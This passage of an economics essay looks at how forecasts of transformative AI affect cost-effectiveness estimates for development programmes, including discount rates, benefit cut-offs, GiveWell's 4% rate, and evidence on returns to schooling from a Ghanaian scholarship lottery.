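One view is that poor countries are poor mainly because of geography. Tropical countries have more heat, more disease and poorer soils, and their income per head fell from about 70% of the level in temperate countries in 1820 to 25% in 1992. AI looks most helpful with these problems. It could speed up the search for drugs against neglected tropical diseases, which cause about 12% of the world's disease burden and get less than 1% of research spending, though companies will still favour drugs for richer patients unless someone pays them to do otherwise. It could also help breed crops that survive drought and improve weather forecasts, which are less accurate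 in the tropics. In sub-Saharan Africa, weather forecasts sent by text message have raised yields by up to 66%. Some of these gains could come early, but Rethink Priorities doubts that they would be enough to close the income gap with rich countries. An analyst may therefore want to assume a shorter lag before AI improves health than before it raises wages.

Many economists put more weight on institutions, meaning the rules that decide whether people can keep what they earn and hold their rulers to account. AI could make these worse. Rulers have often accepted better government because they needed a productive workforce, which they will need less if machines do the work. AI also makes dissent easier to detect and suppress. The boom in demand for minerals may also enrich the wrong people. The Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply and remains one of the poorest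 countries. In Myanmar, rare earth mining boomed after the 2021 coup and helped fund the military regime. In countries like these, the benefits of AI might take a very long time to reach ordinary people, and incomes could fall first.

The third view is about trade. Most countries that escaped poverty did it by moving farm workers into factories that sold cheap goods abroad. If robots in rich countries can do that work for the same price, firms have less reason to build factories in poor ones. Countries that hoped to export services instead face the same problem, because AI threatens jobs in call centres, data entry and basic coding. This doesn't require AGI. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only about 1% over a decade, and warned of "so-so automation", which is good enough to replace workers but too weak to create much new work for them.

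Rethink Priorities concludes that AI may help most with problems that aren't the main reasons countries stay poor, and that damage to institutions and trade could outweigh the gains in health and farming. I think this is a useful corrective to lists of promising apps. But the study is a qualitative argument with no dates or model of incomes, and Rethink Priorities calls for others to model the effects on trade. It also deliberately sets aside superintelligence, the starting point of the strongest argument for a short lag.

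### Why the lag might be short

Past technologies needed skilled people to install and run them, and poor countries had too few. AGI would supply much of that skill. A ministry that can't hire engineers to plan a power grid, or accountants to run a hospital, could use AI for the work at very little cost. Kudymowa cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell by more than 99% in about two years. Many useful models are now small enough to run with a poor internet connection. If AI also designs cheap robots and solar panels, physical shortages, such as a lack of electricity, might ease within a few years.

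This argument applies better to knowledge than to physical goods. During an AI boom, rich countries would want every transformer and solar panel that factories could make, so Malawi would wait a long time for its own. AI also can't make an official approve a permit or make a farmer trust a machine's advice. The lag also depends on when AGI arrives. In 2028 Malawi would have roughly the roads, power lines and phones it has today, but by 2050 it would probably be better connected. Analysts who expect AGI very soon should therefore use a somewhat longer lag, other things being equal.

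Some effects don't depend on local adoption. If a company in Chicago replaces its call-centre contractor in Nairobi with an AI system, people there lose their jobs that month. AI could therefore affect poor countries through exports and remote work before AGI exists, and the early effects may well be bad. They would hit cities and educated workers first. The Malawian farmer has no call-centre job to lose, but AI could remove the one that her daughter, who is learning to read now, might otherwise have had in 2045.

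### A range for the lag

For incomes in a poor rural economy, I would use a lag of 5 to 30 years after AGI, with 15 as the central figure. Fifteen years is about how long mobile phones took to go from rare to common in sub-Saharan Africa. The lag could be as short as five years if very capable AI overcomes most of the obstacles Kudymowa describes, or as long as 30 if poor countries need something more like electricity, with lines to build and maintain. The range is a judgement, and a central figure of 10 or 20 years would also be reasonable.

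The analyst applies the lag by shifting the survival curve to the right. With a lag of 15 years, the chance that AI has changed incomes by 2047 equals the chance of AGI by 2032.

| Lag after AGI | By 2047, survey | By 2047, even mix | By 2060, survey | By 2060, even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 26% | 63% | 48% | 74% |
| 15 years | 10% | 55% | 32% | 66% |
| 30 years | 0% | 0% | 7% | 43% |

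These figures assume that AGI always transforms poor economies eventually. An analyst who thinks there is only a 70% chance of that should multiply the figures by 0.7.

The literacy programme would fall to GiveWell's threshold if it had about a one in three chance of losing all its benefits after 2047. Whether the chance is that high depends more on the choice of forecast than on whether the lag is 5 or 15 years. With either lag, the survey puts the probability below a third and the mixed forecast puts it well above. The mixed forecast gives a probability below a third only once the lag reaches about 18 years.

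A programme that trains young people in Nairobi for online work needs different numbers. I would start its lag at zero and include losses that occur before AGI.

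## Ending the count of benefits early

The simplest way to allow for transformative AI is truncation, which means setting the time horizon earlier than the benefits are likely to end and counting none after it. It takes one change to a spreadsheet and doesn't require a survival curve. But it's easy to cut off the wrong thing, because a programme and its benefits can last for very different lengths of time.

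### An AI tutor for Hindi

*Teaching Hindi Literacy with an AI tutor* (Delaney, 2025) proposed an app that would teach Indian children to read in 15-minute lessons at home on a parent's phone. Delaney works for DEVI Sansthan, an Indian non-profit whose paper-based course had raised Hindi scores by an average of 0.58 standard deviations in several randomised trials. The app was still an English prototype, so Delaney assumed a gain of 0.4 standard deviations, based on that course and on studies of other teaching software.

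The cost-effectiveness model works like this.

1. About 40 million Hindi-speaking children struggle with reading, and the app reaches a fifth of them, or 8 million.
2. A gain of one standard deviation raises lifetime income by 10%, so a gain of 0.4 raises it by 4%.
3. An extra 4% a year for 40 years adds up to 1.6 years' income. Discounting at 3% roughly halves that, to 0.8.
4. Building the app costs $2 million and running it costs $6 million. The project has only a 25% chance of success, so the expected number of users is 2 million, at $4 each.
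5. $4 divided by 0.8 is $5 per income doubling.

The charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship looks for $30 or less, so $5 is very good. The $4 already includes the 25% chance of success, so applying it again would count the risk of failure twice. Halving the benefits is about right if the average pupil starts work six years after the lessons. Delaney also treats a 4% gain as 0.04 of a doubling. The logarithmic formula gives 0.057, which would lower the cost from $5 to about $3.50.

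A commenter who had spent most of their career in software found the $5 figure suspicious. They thought $2 million was too little to build a good app and pointed out that nobody had tested this one. They also objected that the model relied on recent progress in AI but didn't seem to allow for much more of it. Better competitors might appear, the app might quickly become obsolete, and employment might change so much that the income gains would be doubtful.

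Delaney replied that "we are only modelling out 5 years", with no benefits counted after that, and that perhaps the limit should be three years. Delaney added that if AGI did arrive, most analyses of this kind would "go out the window".

### What stops after five years

The five-year limit in the reply almost certainly applies to the years in which children use the app. The wording suggests that it applies to the pupils' extra income, but that is inconsistent with the $5 figure. Five years of a 4% gain is worth at most 0.2 doublings, so the cost would be at least $20 per doubling even if every child started work the day after the last lesson. The children are between 6 and 14, so many of them would earn nothing in that time. The post's table of assumptions also lists a working life of 40 years and no five-year limit.

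ASPE, the US health department's planning and evaluation office, distinguishes an intervention's time frame from the "analytic horizon", the period over which the analyst counts its effects. Delaney shortened the time frame but left the analytic horizon at 40 years of work.

A five-year limit on use is a sensible way to account for the risk that the app will become obsolete. It doesn't address the risk that employment will change, because a child who uses the app in 2027 still gets the full 4% in the 2060s in the model.

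Ending the count early doesn't fully account for competition either. Suppose a better, free app comes out in year 6. The model rightly counts no new pupils from then on. But it still credits Delaney's app with 40 years of higher earnings for a child who learned to read in year 5, although that child could have learned from the rival a year later. Delaney's app would only have helped the child learn to read a year earlier. Google's ReadAlong already has 40 million downloads. Delaney says it doesn't teach beginners how letters correspond to sounds, but Google could presumably add that.

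Shortening the period of use also makes little difference to the result. Of the $4 per user, $1 is for development and $3 is for running costs. If the same number of children join each year and running costs are proportional to the number of users, stopping after three years spreads the development cost over fewer children and raises the total to $4.67 per user. The cost per doubling rises from $5 to about $5.80, or to $10 if the app lasts only one year. An analyst can therefore assume a very short life for an AI product, and the model's result will still depend almost entirely on wages in the 2050s.

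### Cutting off the literacy programme's benefits

The hypothetical literacy programme runs for only one year, so it has no period of use to shorten. Truncation therefore has to remove some of the pupils' extra earnings, which last from year 8 to year 47. The table assumes the lessons take place in 2027 and uses the same 4% discount rate as before.

| Last year counted | Share of value kept | Cost per income doubling | Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark |
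|---|---|---|---|
| Year 47 (2074) | 100% | $46 | 7.1 |
| Year 30 (2057) | 75% | $62 | 5.3 |
| Year 20 (2047) | 50% | $92 | 3.6 |
| Year 15 (2042) | 34% | $136 | 2.4 |
| Year 10 (2037) | 14% | $330 | 1.0 |
| Year 5 (2032) | 0% | No benefits to count | 0 |

The programme reaches GiveWell's threshold of six only if the analyst counts benefits until about 2062. With a five-year horizon, its estimated value is zero regardless of teaching quality, because the pupils are still at school when the count ends.

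Improved seed, whose benefits end after two years, loses nothing from any of these cut-offs. Cash loses very little. According to a GiveWell analysis that GiveDirectly quotes, recipients spend about 60% of a transfer in the first year, and the gains fade out over ten years. A cut-off therefore moves money from programmes with slow benefits to those with fast ones. Moving the date by one year can change which programme looks more cost-effective, and nobody knows enough about AI to set the date that precisely. Suppose the seed cost $15 instead of $10, or about $69 per doubling. The reading lessons cost $70 per doubling if an analyst counts benefits through 2053 and $67 if the count runs through 2054, so the extra year would switch the analyst's choice from the seed to the lessons.

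The same thing happens in models that have nothing to do with AI. *Economic model of community-based falls prevention* compares recommended care with usual care in the UK, using horizons from 5 to 30 years. Gaining one year of healthy life costs more than the £30,000 threshold over a 5-year horizon but less over a 10-year horizon, so whether the programme passes depends on the horizon the analyst chooses.

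This also makes it tempting to choose the cut-off year that gives a believable answer. Delaney considered lowering the app's chance of success because the $5 result looked too good, but thought that changing the inputs to get a plausible result would arguably undermine the whole exercise. For the same reason, an analyst should fix the cut-off before looking at the results.

### What a cut-off assumes about the date

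An analyst who stops counting benefits in 2047 assumes that AI certainly won't change them before then and certainly will have destroyed them afterwards, which hardly anyone believes. An obvious compromise is to stop at the date by which the change is more likely than not, but the resulting estimate can still be very inaccurate.

With an even mix of the short forecast and the expert survey, and a 15-year lag before AI affects rural incomes, the chance that AI has changed those incomes passes 50% in 2046. If the analyst stops counting benefits then, the literacy programme keeps 47% of its value and costs $98 per doubling. If the analyst instead multiplies each year's benefit by the probability that the change hasn't happened yet, still assuming that benefits are worth nothing afterwards, the programme keeps 61% and costs $76. The cut-off understates the programme's value because it ignores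 later years, even though the chance that incomes are much as they would have been without AI is still 45% in 2047 and almost 25% in 2074.

With the expert survey alone, stopping the count when the chance of a change passes 50% overstates the benefits instead. That happens in about 2072, and stopping there keeps 98% of the value. Weighting each year's benefits by the probability that the change hasn't happened yet keeps only 85%, because the change could easily come decades earlier. At 85%, the programme barely reaches GiveWell's threshold rather than clearing it comfortably.

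With the mixed forecast, a cut-off in about 2051 would give the right total, but the same date wouldn't work for other programmes. Suppose a nutrition programme for newborns raises their incomes from year 18 to year 57. Weighting by probability would keep 36% of its value, while a cut-off in 2051 would keep 30% and one in 2046 only 10%. To find the right cut-off for each programme, an analyst would first have to do the probability-weighted calculation, and would then have no reason to use a cut-off.

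### Why zero afterwards?

A cut-off also sets the after-arrival multiplier to zero. The best argument for this comes from work on animal welfare. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and Ben_West (2025) considered campaigns that persuade companies such as McDonald's to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They doubted that the pledges would mean much once AI had transformed the economy, because McDonald's and egg farms might no longer exist. They also thought an intervention designed for today's world could easily do harm in a very different one. Without a specific reason to expect good effects to last, they would count those effects as about zero. They called ignoring everything after ten years "viable but very simplistic", and sketched a 10% yearly penalty as well.

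Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on farm animals at the time, asked in reply why the value should be zero. Bollard described six kinds of world in 2050. In three of them the pledge no longer matters, for instance because everyone eats cultivated meat. In the other three it could survive, either because AI is less important than people expect or because people still want cheap, convenient food and McDonald's has no particular reason to go back to cages. Ben West answered that even the normal-looking futures would probably be stranger than Bollard imagined. West argued that companies already feel justified in dropping their pledges when egg prices rise by 40%, and that the arrival of robot managers would give them a stronger justification. But West also said the claim was only that analysts shouldn't assume by default that a pledge will keep its value. That is a good reason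 to use a multiplier below 1, but not a multiplier of zero.

The argument is weaker still for reading. If a policy might do good or harm after AI arrives, and we have no idea which, its expected value could be about zero. But reading is unlikely to make people much poorer. It might lead someone to give up farming for a clerical job that AI then destroys, but in most futures, at worst, reading stops raising their pay. If the possible effects range from nothing to a gain, their average is above zero. An analyst who assigns schooling no benefit after AI arrives therefore needs a reason to think the wage gain will almost certainly vanish.

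Health economists disagree about whether to stop counting benefits when the evidence runs out. ASPE recommends a horizon long enough to include every important effect, but lets analysts stop earlier if they lack the data to model later ones. iDSI's *Time Horizon*, guidance for economic evaluations of health programmes, says that the length of the available evidence should never set the horizon, and that analysts should project costs and effects beyond it. iDSI's approach is better, because leaving those years out treats their costs and effects as zero.

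### When a cut-off is reasonable

A cut-off is fine when what it removes is short-lived. An analyst can reasonably assume that nobody will use a 2027 reading app in 2035, as long as they treat the pupils' later earnings separately. YHEC's *Time horizon* (2016) similarly allows that, in health economics, a short horizon may suit some acute illnesses whose long-term consequences matter less.

Ending the count early is also a quick way to test whether a programme depends on distant benefits to be cost-effective. If average pupils of the Hindi app start work in year 6 and the analyst counts no benefits after year 10, the app still costs only about $25 per doubling, which is under Charity Entrepreneurship's $30 limit. The app therefore passes regardless of what happens in the 2050s, provided one accepts Delaney's other assumptions, which are a lot to accept. A programme that fails the test might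 still be excellent, so the analyst then has to do the fuller calculation.

Some funders may prefer a payback rule, under which a programme has to justify its cost by a certain date. *Cost-effectiveness of community-based interventions for type 2 diabetes management in Indonesia* (Irawan, Anggriani and colleagues, 2026) models diabetes programmes over 5, 10, 15 and 25 years. It finds that a programme of regular monitoring and help with changing habits would save Indonesia's health insurer more than it cost by year 5. An insurer that believed this could fund the programme without a view on AI in the 2040s. However, the early savings depend heavily on the assumption that monitoring costs very little. The model gives monitoring less than a hundredth of the cost weight of health education.

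The literacy programme matches GiveWell's benchmark by 2037 but doesn't reach six times the benchmark until about 2062. These dates are helpful because a funder can compare them directly with AI forecasts. They are a poor way to rank programmes, though, because a payback rule ignores benefits that come after the payback date. If two reading programmes both matched the benchmark by 2037, the rule would rank them equally, even if one programme's gains faded the next year and the other's lasted until 2074.

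## Adding the chance of AI to the discount rate

A cut-off treats one year's benefits as safe and the next year's as lost. An analyst can avoid this jump by marking benefits down a little more with each year that passes. Suppose there is a constant chance *h* each year that AI ends the benefit. The chance that the benefit still exists in year *t* is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and with an ordinary discount rate *r* it is worth

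((1 − *h*)/(1 + *r*))^*t*

of its face value. For small numbers, this is almost the same as discounting at *r* + *h*. The practice has philosophical defenders too. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* holds that it is rational to give future wellbeing less weight because it might never come about. That doesn't require anyone to think that future people matter less.

### What GiveWell's 4% consists of

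GiveWell's discount rate already includes an allowance of this kind. GiveWell (2020) added up three components in a rough internal document.

| Component | Rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Improving circumstances | 1.7% | People will be richer later, so a given percentage gain will matter less to them |
| Compounding non-monetary benefits | 0.9% | Earlier income can reduce stress and improve nutrition, and these effects build up |
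| Temporal uncertainty | 1.4% | Something might stop the benefits from arriving |

GiveWell's examples of what might stop a programme's benefits include "major changes in economic structure", catastrophe and political instability. James Snowden, the researcher mainly responsible for the rate, chose 1.4% by judgement. An earlier GiveWell document had put the figure at about 0.5%. *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates* (Joshi, 2022) quotes its list of possible causes, which includes "radically different labor markets". So GiveWell had thought of the problem by 2018, even if it had done little to measure it.

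The 0.9% has an even weaker basis. Snowden explained its history to Kudymowa and Hu for *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which GiveWell commissioned from Rethink Priorities in 2023. The figure was originally 1.9%, to reflect the returns people could earn by investing money they received early. Long-term evidence from GiveDirectly weakened that argument, and Snowden wanted to cut the figure to zero. Caitlin McGugan, who provided a second opinion on the rate, thought there might be other benefits that compound, so they roughly halved it. McGugan would have set the overall rate at 6%, but considered 4% reasonable.

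GiveWell doesn't appear to have changed the rate since. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (January 2026) still took 4% as the current figure.

### The argument for a higher rate

The 2022 forum post that called the 1.4% too low used two forecasts from that year. One gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, equivalent to 3.8% a year. The other, an expert survey, had a median date of 2059, equivalent to 1.9% a year. Both rates exceed 1.4% even without allowing for wars, coups or pandemics. The post suggested a total rate of about 7% for the earlier date and 5% for the later one. In GiveWell's model, a 7% rate would cut the estimated value of deworming by 45–46%, and a 5% rate by 19%.

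The literacy programme's benefits have the same timing as deworming's, so they lose the same share of their value at each discount rate. The programme's cost per income doubling rises from $46 to $57 at a 5% rate and to $84 at 7%. The 5% rate is enough to lower its cost-effectiveness to 5.8 times the benchmark, just below GiveWell's threshold.

An analyst can also apply the yearly chance of AI directly. With a 3.8% chance and a 4% discount rate, each year's benefit is worth 0.962/1.04, or 92.5%, of the previous year's. Adding up years 8 to 47 gives 6.8 years of the gain, compared with 15.0 using the discount rate alone. With a 12.9% chance, equivalent to even odds of AI within five years, the total falls to 1.5 years.

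| Yearly chance that AI ends the benefit | Lag before the chance applies | Discounted years of the gain | Cost per income doubling | Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 15.0 | $46 | 7.1 |
| 3.8% | None | 6.8 | $102 | 3.2 |
| 3.8% | 10 years | 10.0 | $70 | 4.7 |
| 12.9% | None | 1.5 | $468 | 0.7 |
| 12.9% | 10 years | 5.6 | $125 | 2.6 |

Health programmes are much less sensitive to the discount rate. When Joshi put a 10% rate into GiveWell's model, the estimated value of one deworming charity fell by about two thirds, but that of the Against Malaria Foundation's nets fell by only 14%. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, long-term income effects make up 20–30% of the benefits of its top charities. So even a rate high enough to wipe them out would leave at least 70% of the charities'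 value. When a reader asked about using a 10% rate, GiveWell said it didn't expect this to change its list of top charities, which no longer includes deworming.

### AI may arrive late, or leave something behind

Readers of the 2022 post objected that it ignored the time AI's effects would take to reach the poorest countries. The author agreed that this weakened the conclusion, and said they had been picturing a world that quickly either collapsed or grew by at least 20% a year.

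The table shows the effect of a lag. With a ten-year lag, an analyst applies no AI discount for the first ten years, then multiplies by 0.962 for each later year. Years 8 to 10 keep their full value of 2.1, and the next 37 years add 7.9, for a total of 10.0. The lag therefore restores almost 40% of the value that the 3.8% annual chance of AI took away. The lag matters more when AI is forecast to arrive sooner. At 12.9% a year, a ten-year lag makes the programme look nearly four times as valuable as it would with no lag.

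Adding the full probability of AI's arrival to the discount rate sets the after-arrival multiplier to zero, as a cut-off does, so gains after AI arrives count for nothing. If pupils kept half of each year's gain after arrival, the programme would be worth 10.9 years, assuming a 3.8% annual chance of arrival and no lag. For programmes that save lives, one reader suggested discounting only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe, since AI might make survivors' lives longer and better.

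That would be a far smaller discount. Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy told Kudymowa and Hu that the organisation would generally use 0.225% a year for the risk of extinction over horizons of more than 25 years. Joshi estimated 2.3% a year for all the catastrophes that might cancel a programme's benefits, including 1% for pandemics and only 0.1% for AI. The AI figure spreads Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 over the century. These estimates are consistent with the 3.8%, because even if people survive AI, employers may no longer pay more for clerks who read well.

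Joshi also noticed that GiveWell discounted future income for the risk of collapse, but not the value of a saved life. A child who survives malaria in 2028 and dies in a catastrophe in 2033 has gained five years of life rather than a normal lifetime.

### Counting AI twice

An analyst who adds 3.8% to GiveWell's 4% may be counting some of the AI risk twice, because the 4% includes a 1.4% allowance that covers major economic change. GiveWell hasn't said how much of that 1.4% is for AI. If none of it is, adding the full 3.8% is correct and the literacy programme is worth 6.8 years of the gain. If all of it is, the analyst should add the 3.8% to the remaining 2.6%, which gives a rate of 6.4% and a value of 8.8 years.

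The 7% in the 2022 post is a compromise between these. It raises the total allowance for uncertainty from 1.4% to 4.4%. With 3.8% of that for AI, only 0.6% remains for all other risks, which seems low for places with a history of coups and civil war. It would be better to give AI its own row in the spreadsheet and estimate the total for other risks separately. Readers could then tell the two apart, and the analyst could update the AI row when forecasts change.

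### Growth and the value of a raise

GiveWell's 1.7% for improving circumstances can bring AI into the model a second time, because it depends on how fast incomes grow. Economists often write the wellbeing that someone gets from consumption *c* as

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − *η*)/(1 − *η*)

where *η* (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. When *η* is exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm.

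The value of one extra dollar is the derivative of utility, *c*^(−*η*). If consumption grows at a rate *g*, the value of a fixed dollar gain therefore falls by about *ηg* a year. A 1% raise, however, adds more dollars when income is higher. It adds 0.01*c* dollars, each worth *c*^(−*η*), so its value is 0.01 × *c*^(1 − *η*), which falls by about (*η* − 1)*g* a year. Under log utility, *η* is 1, so growth doesn't affect the value of a percentage gain.

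GiveWell uses 1.59 for *η* and 3% for growth. On these figures a fixed dollar gain loses about 4.8% of its value a year and a percentage gain about 1.8%. (GiveWell's 1.7% comes from a small arithmetical error, according to Kudymowa and Hu.)

If AI raises growth in Malawi to 10% a year and reading still adds 1% to pay, the discount rate doesn't change under log utility. With GiveWell's 1.59, though, the growth component rises to nearly 6% and the overall rate to about 8%. This is almost the same as adding a 3.8% yearly chance that the benefit disappears, even though nobody has lost any income. An analyst shouldn't make both adjustments, because adding the 3.8% already writes off every year after AI has transformed the economy, and growth is ordinary in the years that remain.

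GiveWell uses two values of *η*. When it compares programmes, it counts every income doubling equally, which implies that *η* is 1 (logarithmic utility), but its discount rate relies on 1.59. Snowden said the logarithm was for convenience and that the value of money probably falls faster than that as income rises. *We should value income doublings equally across time and place*, Nico's 2024 post for Founders Pledge, illustrates the odd results of using both values. It compares two people in Madagascar, one living on $500 a year now and the other on $2,500 in the future, after incomes there have grown. GiveWell's deworming model gives a doubling for the richer person only about a third of the weight it gives a doubling for the poorer one. If the person on $2,500 instead lived in Côte d'Ivoire today, GiveWell would count the two doublings equally.

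Setting *η* to 1 everywhere removes the growth component. Nico thinks the 0.9% component should be removed too, because it probably also reflects the idea that income gains matter less to richer people. Removing both leaves a discount rate of 1.4% and nearly doubles the rating of the deworming charity Unlimit Health, from 12.1 to 23.2. Using a higher *η* everywhere would also be consistent, but analysts would then have to compare incomes between countries. With the *η* of 1.87 that Nico infers from GiveWell's rate, doubling an income in Malawi is worth 3.4 times as much as doubling one in Kenya.

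For the literacy programme, a 1.4% rate gives 27.6 years of the gain instead of 15.0. If the analyst replaces that 1.4% with a 3.8% chance of AI, the value falls to 15.2 years, close to the original 15.0. So someone who rejects two of GiveWell's three components and thinks the third is much too low could still reach roughly GiveWell's answer.

### What reviewers made of the 4%

Kudymowa and Hu recommended a small increase to 4.3%, mainly because they expected growth of 3.3% instead of 3%. They kept the 1.4% for uncertainty, but with low confidence, and said they had spent little time on it, so their review does little to answer the argument about AI. They noted that using an *η* of 1 consistently would lower the rate to 2.3%.

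The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, then asked specialists to assess the review. The first evaluator agreed with 4.3% but considered the inputs extremely uncertain. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) called the review too long for such an imprecise exercise. The right rates for different regions probably differ by at least 0.3 percentage points, so a funder that works in several of them has little reason to worry about the difference between 4.0% and 4.3%. In the literacy example, raising the rate from 4.0% to 4.3% reduces the programme's value by 6%, whereas a 3.8% chance of AI with no lag reduces it by 55%.

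*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) makes a more important criticism. GiveWell applies its 4% to gains in the logarithm of consumption, which are in effect percentage gains, so the equivalent rate for fixed amounts of money is more than 7%. The difference comes from the growth term. If incomes grow by 3% a year, a fixed sum becomes a smaller percentage of income each year, so the equivalent rate is 1.04 × 1.03 − 1, or 7.1%.

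This means analysts can't compare GiveWell's 4% directly with the 5% in a benefit-cost study that counts dollars. With 3% growth, the study's rate is equivalent to only about 1.9% on percentage gains, so it discounts future gains less than GiveWell does, despite the higher figure. The second evaluator thought 4.0% or 4.3% reasonable "for monetary terms", but if 4% is right for money, the matching rate for percentage gains is about 1%, which would double the literacy programme's value.

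### Averaging over rates

With so much disagreement, an analyst might reasonably put some weight on several rates. The right way to combine them is to calculate the programme's value at each rate and average those values, rather than average the rates. *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion to the 2022 post on AI, explains that a programme's value rises more when the rate falls by two points than it drops when the rate rises by two points. Averaging the values therefore makes programmes with slow benefits look better than averaging the rates does. The companion post tries three illustrative sets of probabilities, including an even chance of 2% or 6%, and finds that the value of deworming could rise by 10% or more.

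The literacy programme is worth 23.8 years of the gain at a 2% discount rate and 10.0 years at 6%. The average of the two is 16.9 years, which is 12% more than the 15.0 years at a flat 4%.

The effective rate also falls over time. In the first year, the average of the two discount factors shrinks by about 4%. A $1 benefit in year 40 is worth 45 cents today at 2% but only 10 cents at 6%. Most of the average then comes from the 2% case, so the average shrinks by only 2.6% in the following year. Joshi describes the same effect for rates of 3% and 5%, and thinks it justifies lowering GiveWell's rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

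The effect is much larger for AI because the forecasts differ so much. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of transformative AI is equally likely to be 12.9% or 1.9%. The average chance is 7.4%, and using that in the model gives the literacy programme a value of 3.6 years. Calculating the value separately for each chance and averaging the two results gives 5.7 years, about 60% more. After 20 years without transformative AI, the higher figure would almost certainly be wrong, and the chance for the next year would have fallen from 7.4% to about 2.8%.

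In the comments on *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, a reader asked why the Rethink Priorities review had left out this proposal. The reply was that GiveWell and the reviewers had agreed to exclude it. Averaging is easier to justify for the chance of AI than for *η*, because *η* partly reflects a moral judgement about how much a rich person's gain should count.

A single extra rate can give the right total for a particular programme. With the even mix of forecasts and the 15-year lag, adding a 2.3% yearly chance to the 4% reproduces the literacy programme's probability-weighted value, which is 61% of the original. With the expert survey alone, 0.7% is enough. But these rates don't carry over to other programmes. For the nutrition programme, whose benefits run from year 18 to year 57, adding 2.3% would leave 48% of the value, while the correct year-by-year weighting leaves 36%. A constant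 rate spreads the risk evenly, but this forecast has almost no risk for 15 years and then a great deal in the next five.

Weighting each year by the survival curve avoids this problem and takes only one more column in the spreadsheet. The discount rate then has to cover only the ordinary reasons for discounting.

### Can interest rates serve as a check?

Market interest rates are one possible check on whether AI forecasts are believable, because investors have money at stake. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect to be dead by then. Either belief should push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy that grows at 30% a year once transformative AI arrives, and finds that interest rates would settle at about 35%.

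In May 2023, the one-year real rate in the United States was 1.2% and the 30-year rate was 1.6%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) called the one-year figure "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years.

The one-year rate is a poor test of whether investors expect an AI boom. Suppose investors have log utility and no impatience, and expect ordinary growth of 2% but see a 3.8% chance each year of a permanent jump to 30%. They would want a one-year rate of about 2.8%, compared with 2% if they ignored AI, and economists would struggle to spot that difference among everything else that moves interest rates. The 30-year rate would be about 5.5%, because after decades of 30% growth the bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to its owner. So the 1.6% is decent evidence that bond investors in 2023 weren't expecting an AI boom that they would share in.

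Bond investors might still have expected AI to transform the economy. Someone who thinks AI will take their job has a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Investors may also have been wrong, as most forecasters have been about the speed of AI progress since then. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) treats markets as a noisy but useful addition to other indicators, which seems about right.

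However, large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, which suggests that transformative AI may be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that a company may spend because falling behind a rival would be disastrous, whether or not it thinks transformative AI is close. The few companies with this much money may also have few other ways to invest it.

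Market rates could at best help an analyst choose *h* for rich countries. American bond prices contain almost no information about how long AI will take to reach rural Malawi, or whether Malawian employers will still pay more for workers who can read.

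## What schooling is known to add to earnings today

Any adjustment for AI multiplies an estimate of the current return to schooling, which is the percentage by which a year of schooling, or a given gain in test scores, raises earnings. This return is hard to estimate. People with more schooling earn more almost everywhere, but they also tend to have richer parents and to have already been good at exams. Very few experiments have followed pupils for long enough to separate these causes.

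### A scholarship lottery in Ghana

The best experiment on schooling in a poor country began in 2008. *The Impact of Secondary School Subsidies on Career Trajectories* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2024) followed 2,064 rural Ghanaian teenagers who had been admitted to public secondary schools but hadn't enrolled, nearly always because they couldn't pay the fees. A lottery gave 682 of them a full scholarship, worth about $480 to a student who finished. Of the winners, 73% completed secondary school, compared with 45% of the others. Winners got 1.26 more years of schooling on average and scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on a test of practical maths and reading.

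Any effect on earnings took much longer to appear. Eleven years after the lottery, winners earned only 2.5% more than the others, which could easily be chance. After 15 years, according to a 2026 revision of the paper, they earned 11% more, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 23%. Dividing 11% by the winners' 1.26 extra years of school gives a return of about 9% for each extra year.

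In the 2024 version of the paper, women who won scholarships earned 30% more than other women by 2023, while men who won earned about 2% more than other men. The estimate for men is too imprecise to rule out either no gain or a large one.

Much of the women's gain came from government jobs, mostly in teaching and nursing. A scholarship raised a woman's chance of having a government job by 6.7 percentage points, and these jobs paid about three times as much as other work women did. That alone would raise women's average earnings by around 13%, a little under half of the 30% gain. In the 2026 revision, government jobs account for roughly half of the gain for women and men combined.

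If the government hires a fixed number of nurses, a scholarship winner who becomes one takes a post that someone else would have filled. Unless she is a better nurse than that person, the country gains nothing, and a model that counts only her higher pay overstates the benefit. Duflo and colleagues think it plausible that winners' gains came largely at other people's expense.

A model that counts income doublings can also overstate the benefit of such concentrated gains if it averages them across all women. If 6.7% of women triple their incomes, the average benefit is 0.067 × ln 3/ln 2, or 0.11 doublings per woman per year. Treating the same money as a 13% raise for every woman would give 0.18.

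The competition for government jobs helps explain why the gains took so long to appear. Before the lottery, 70% of the students expected to have a government job by age 25 if they finished secondary school, but only 6% of those who finished had one by 26. Many spent years reapplying to training colleges instead of building a career. A change in the length of secondary school also sent two year groups into the job market at once, and the government later froze most hiring outside health and education. A model that started the women's income gain at graduation would start it about eight years too early and understate how much of it AI could affect.

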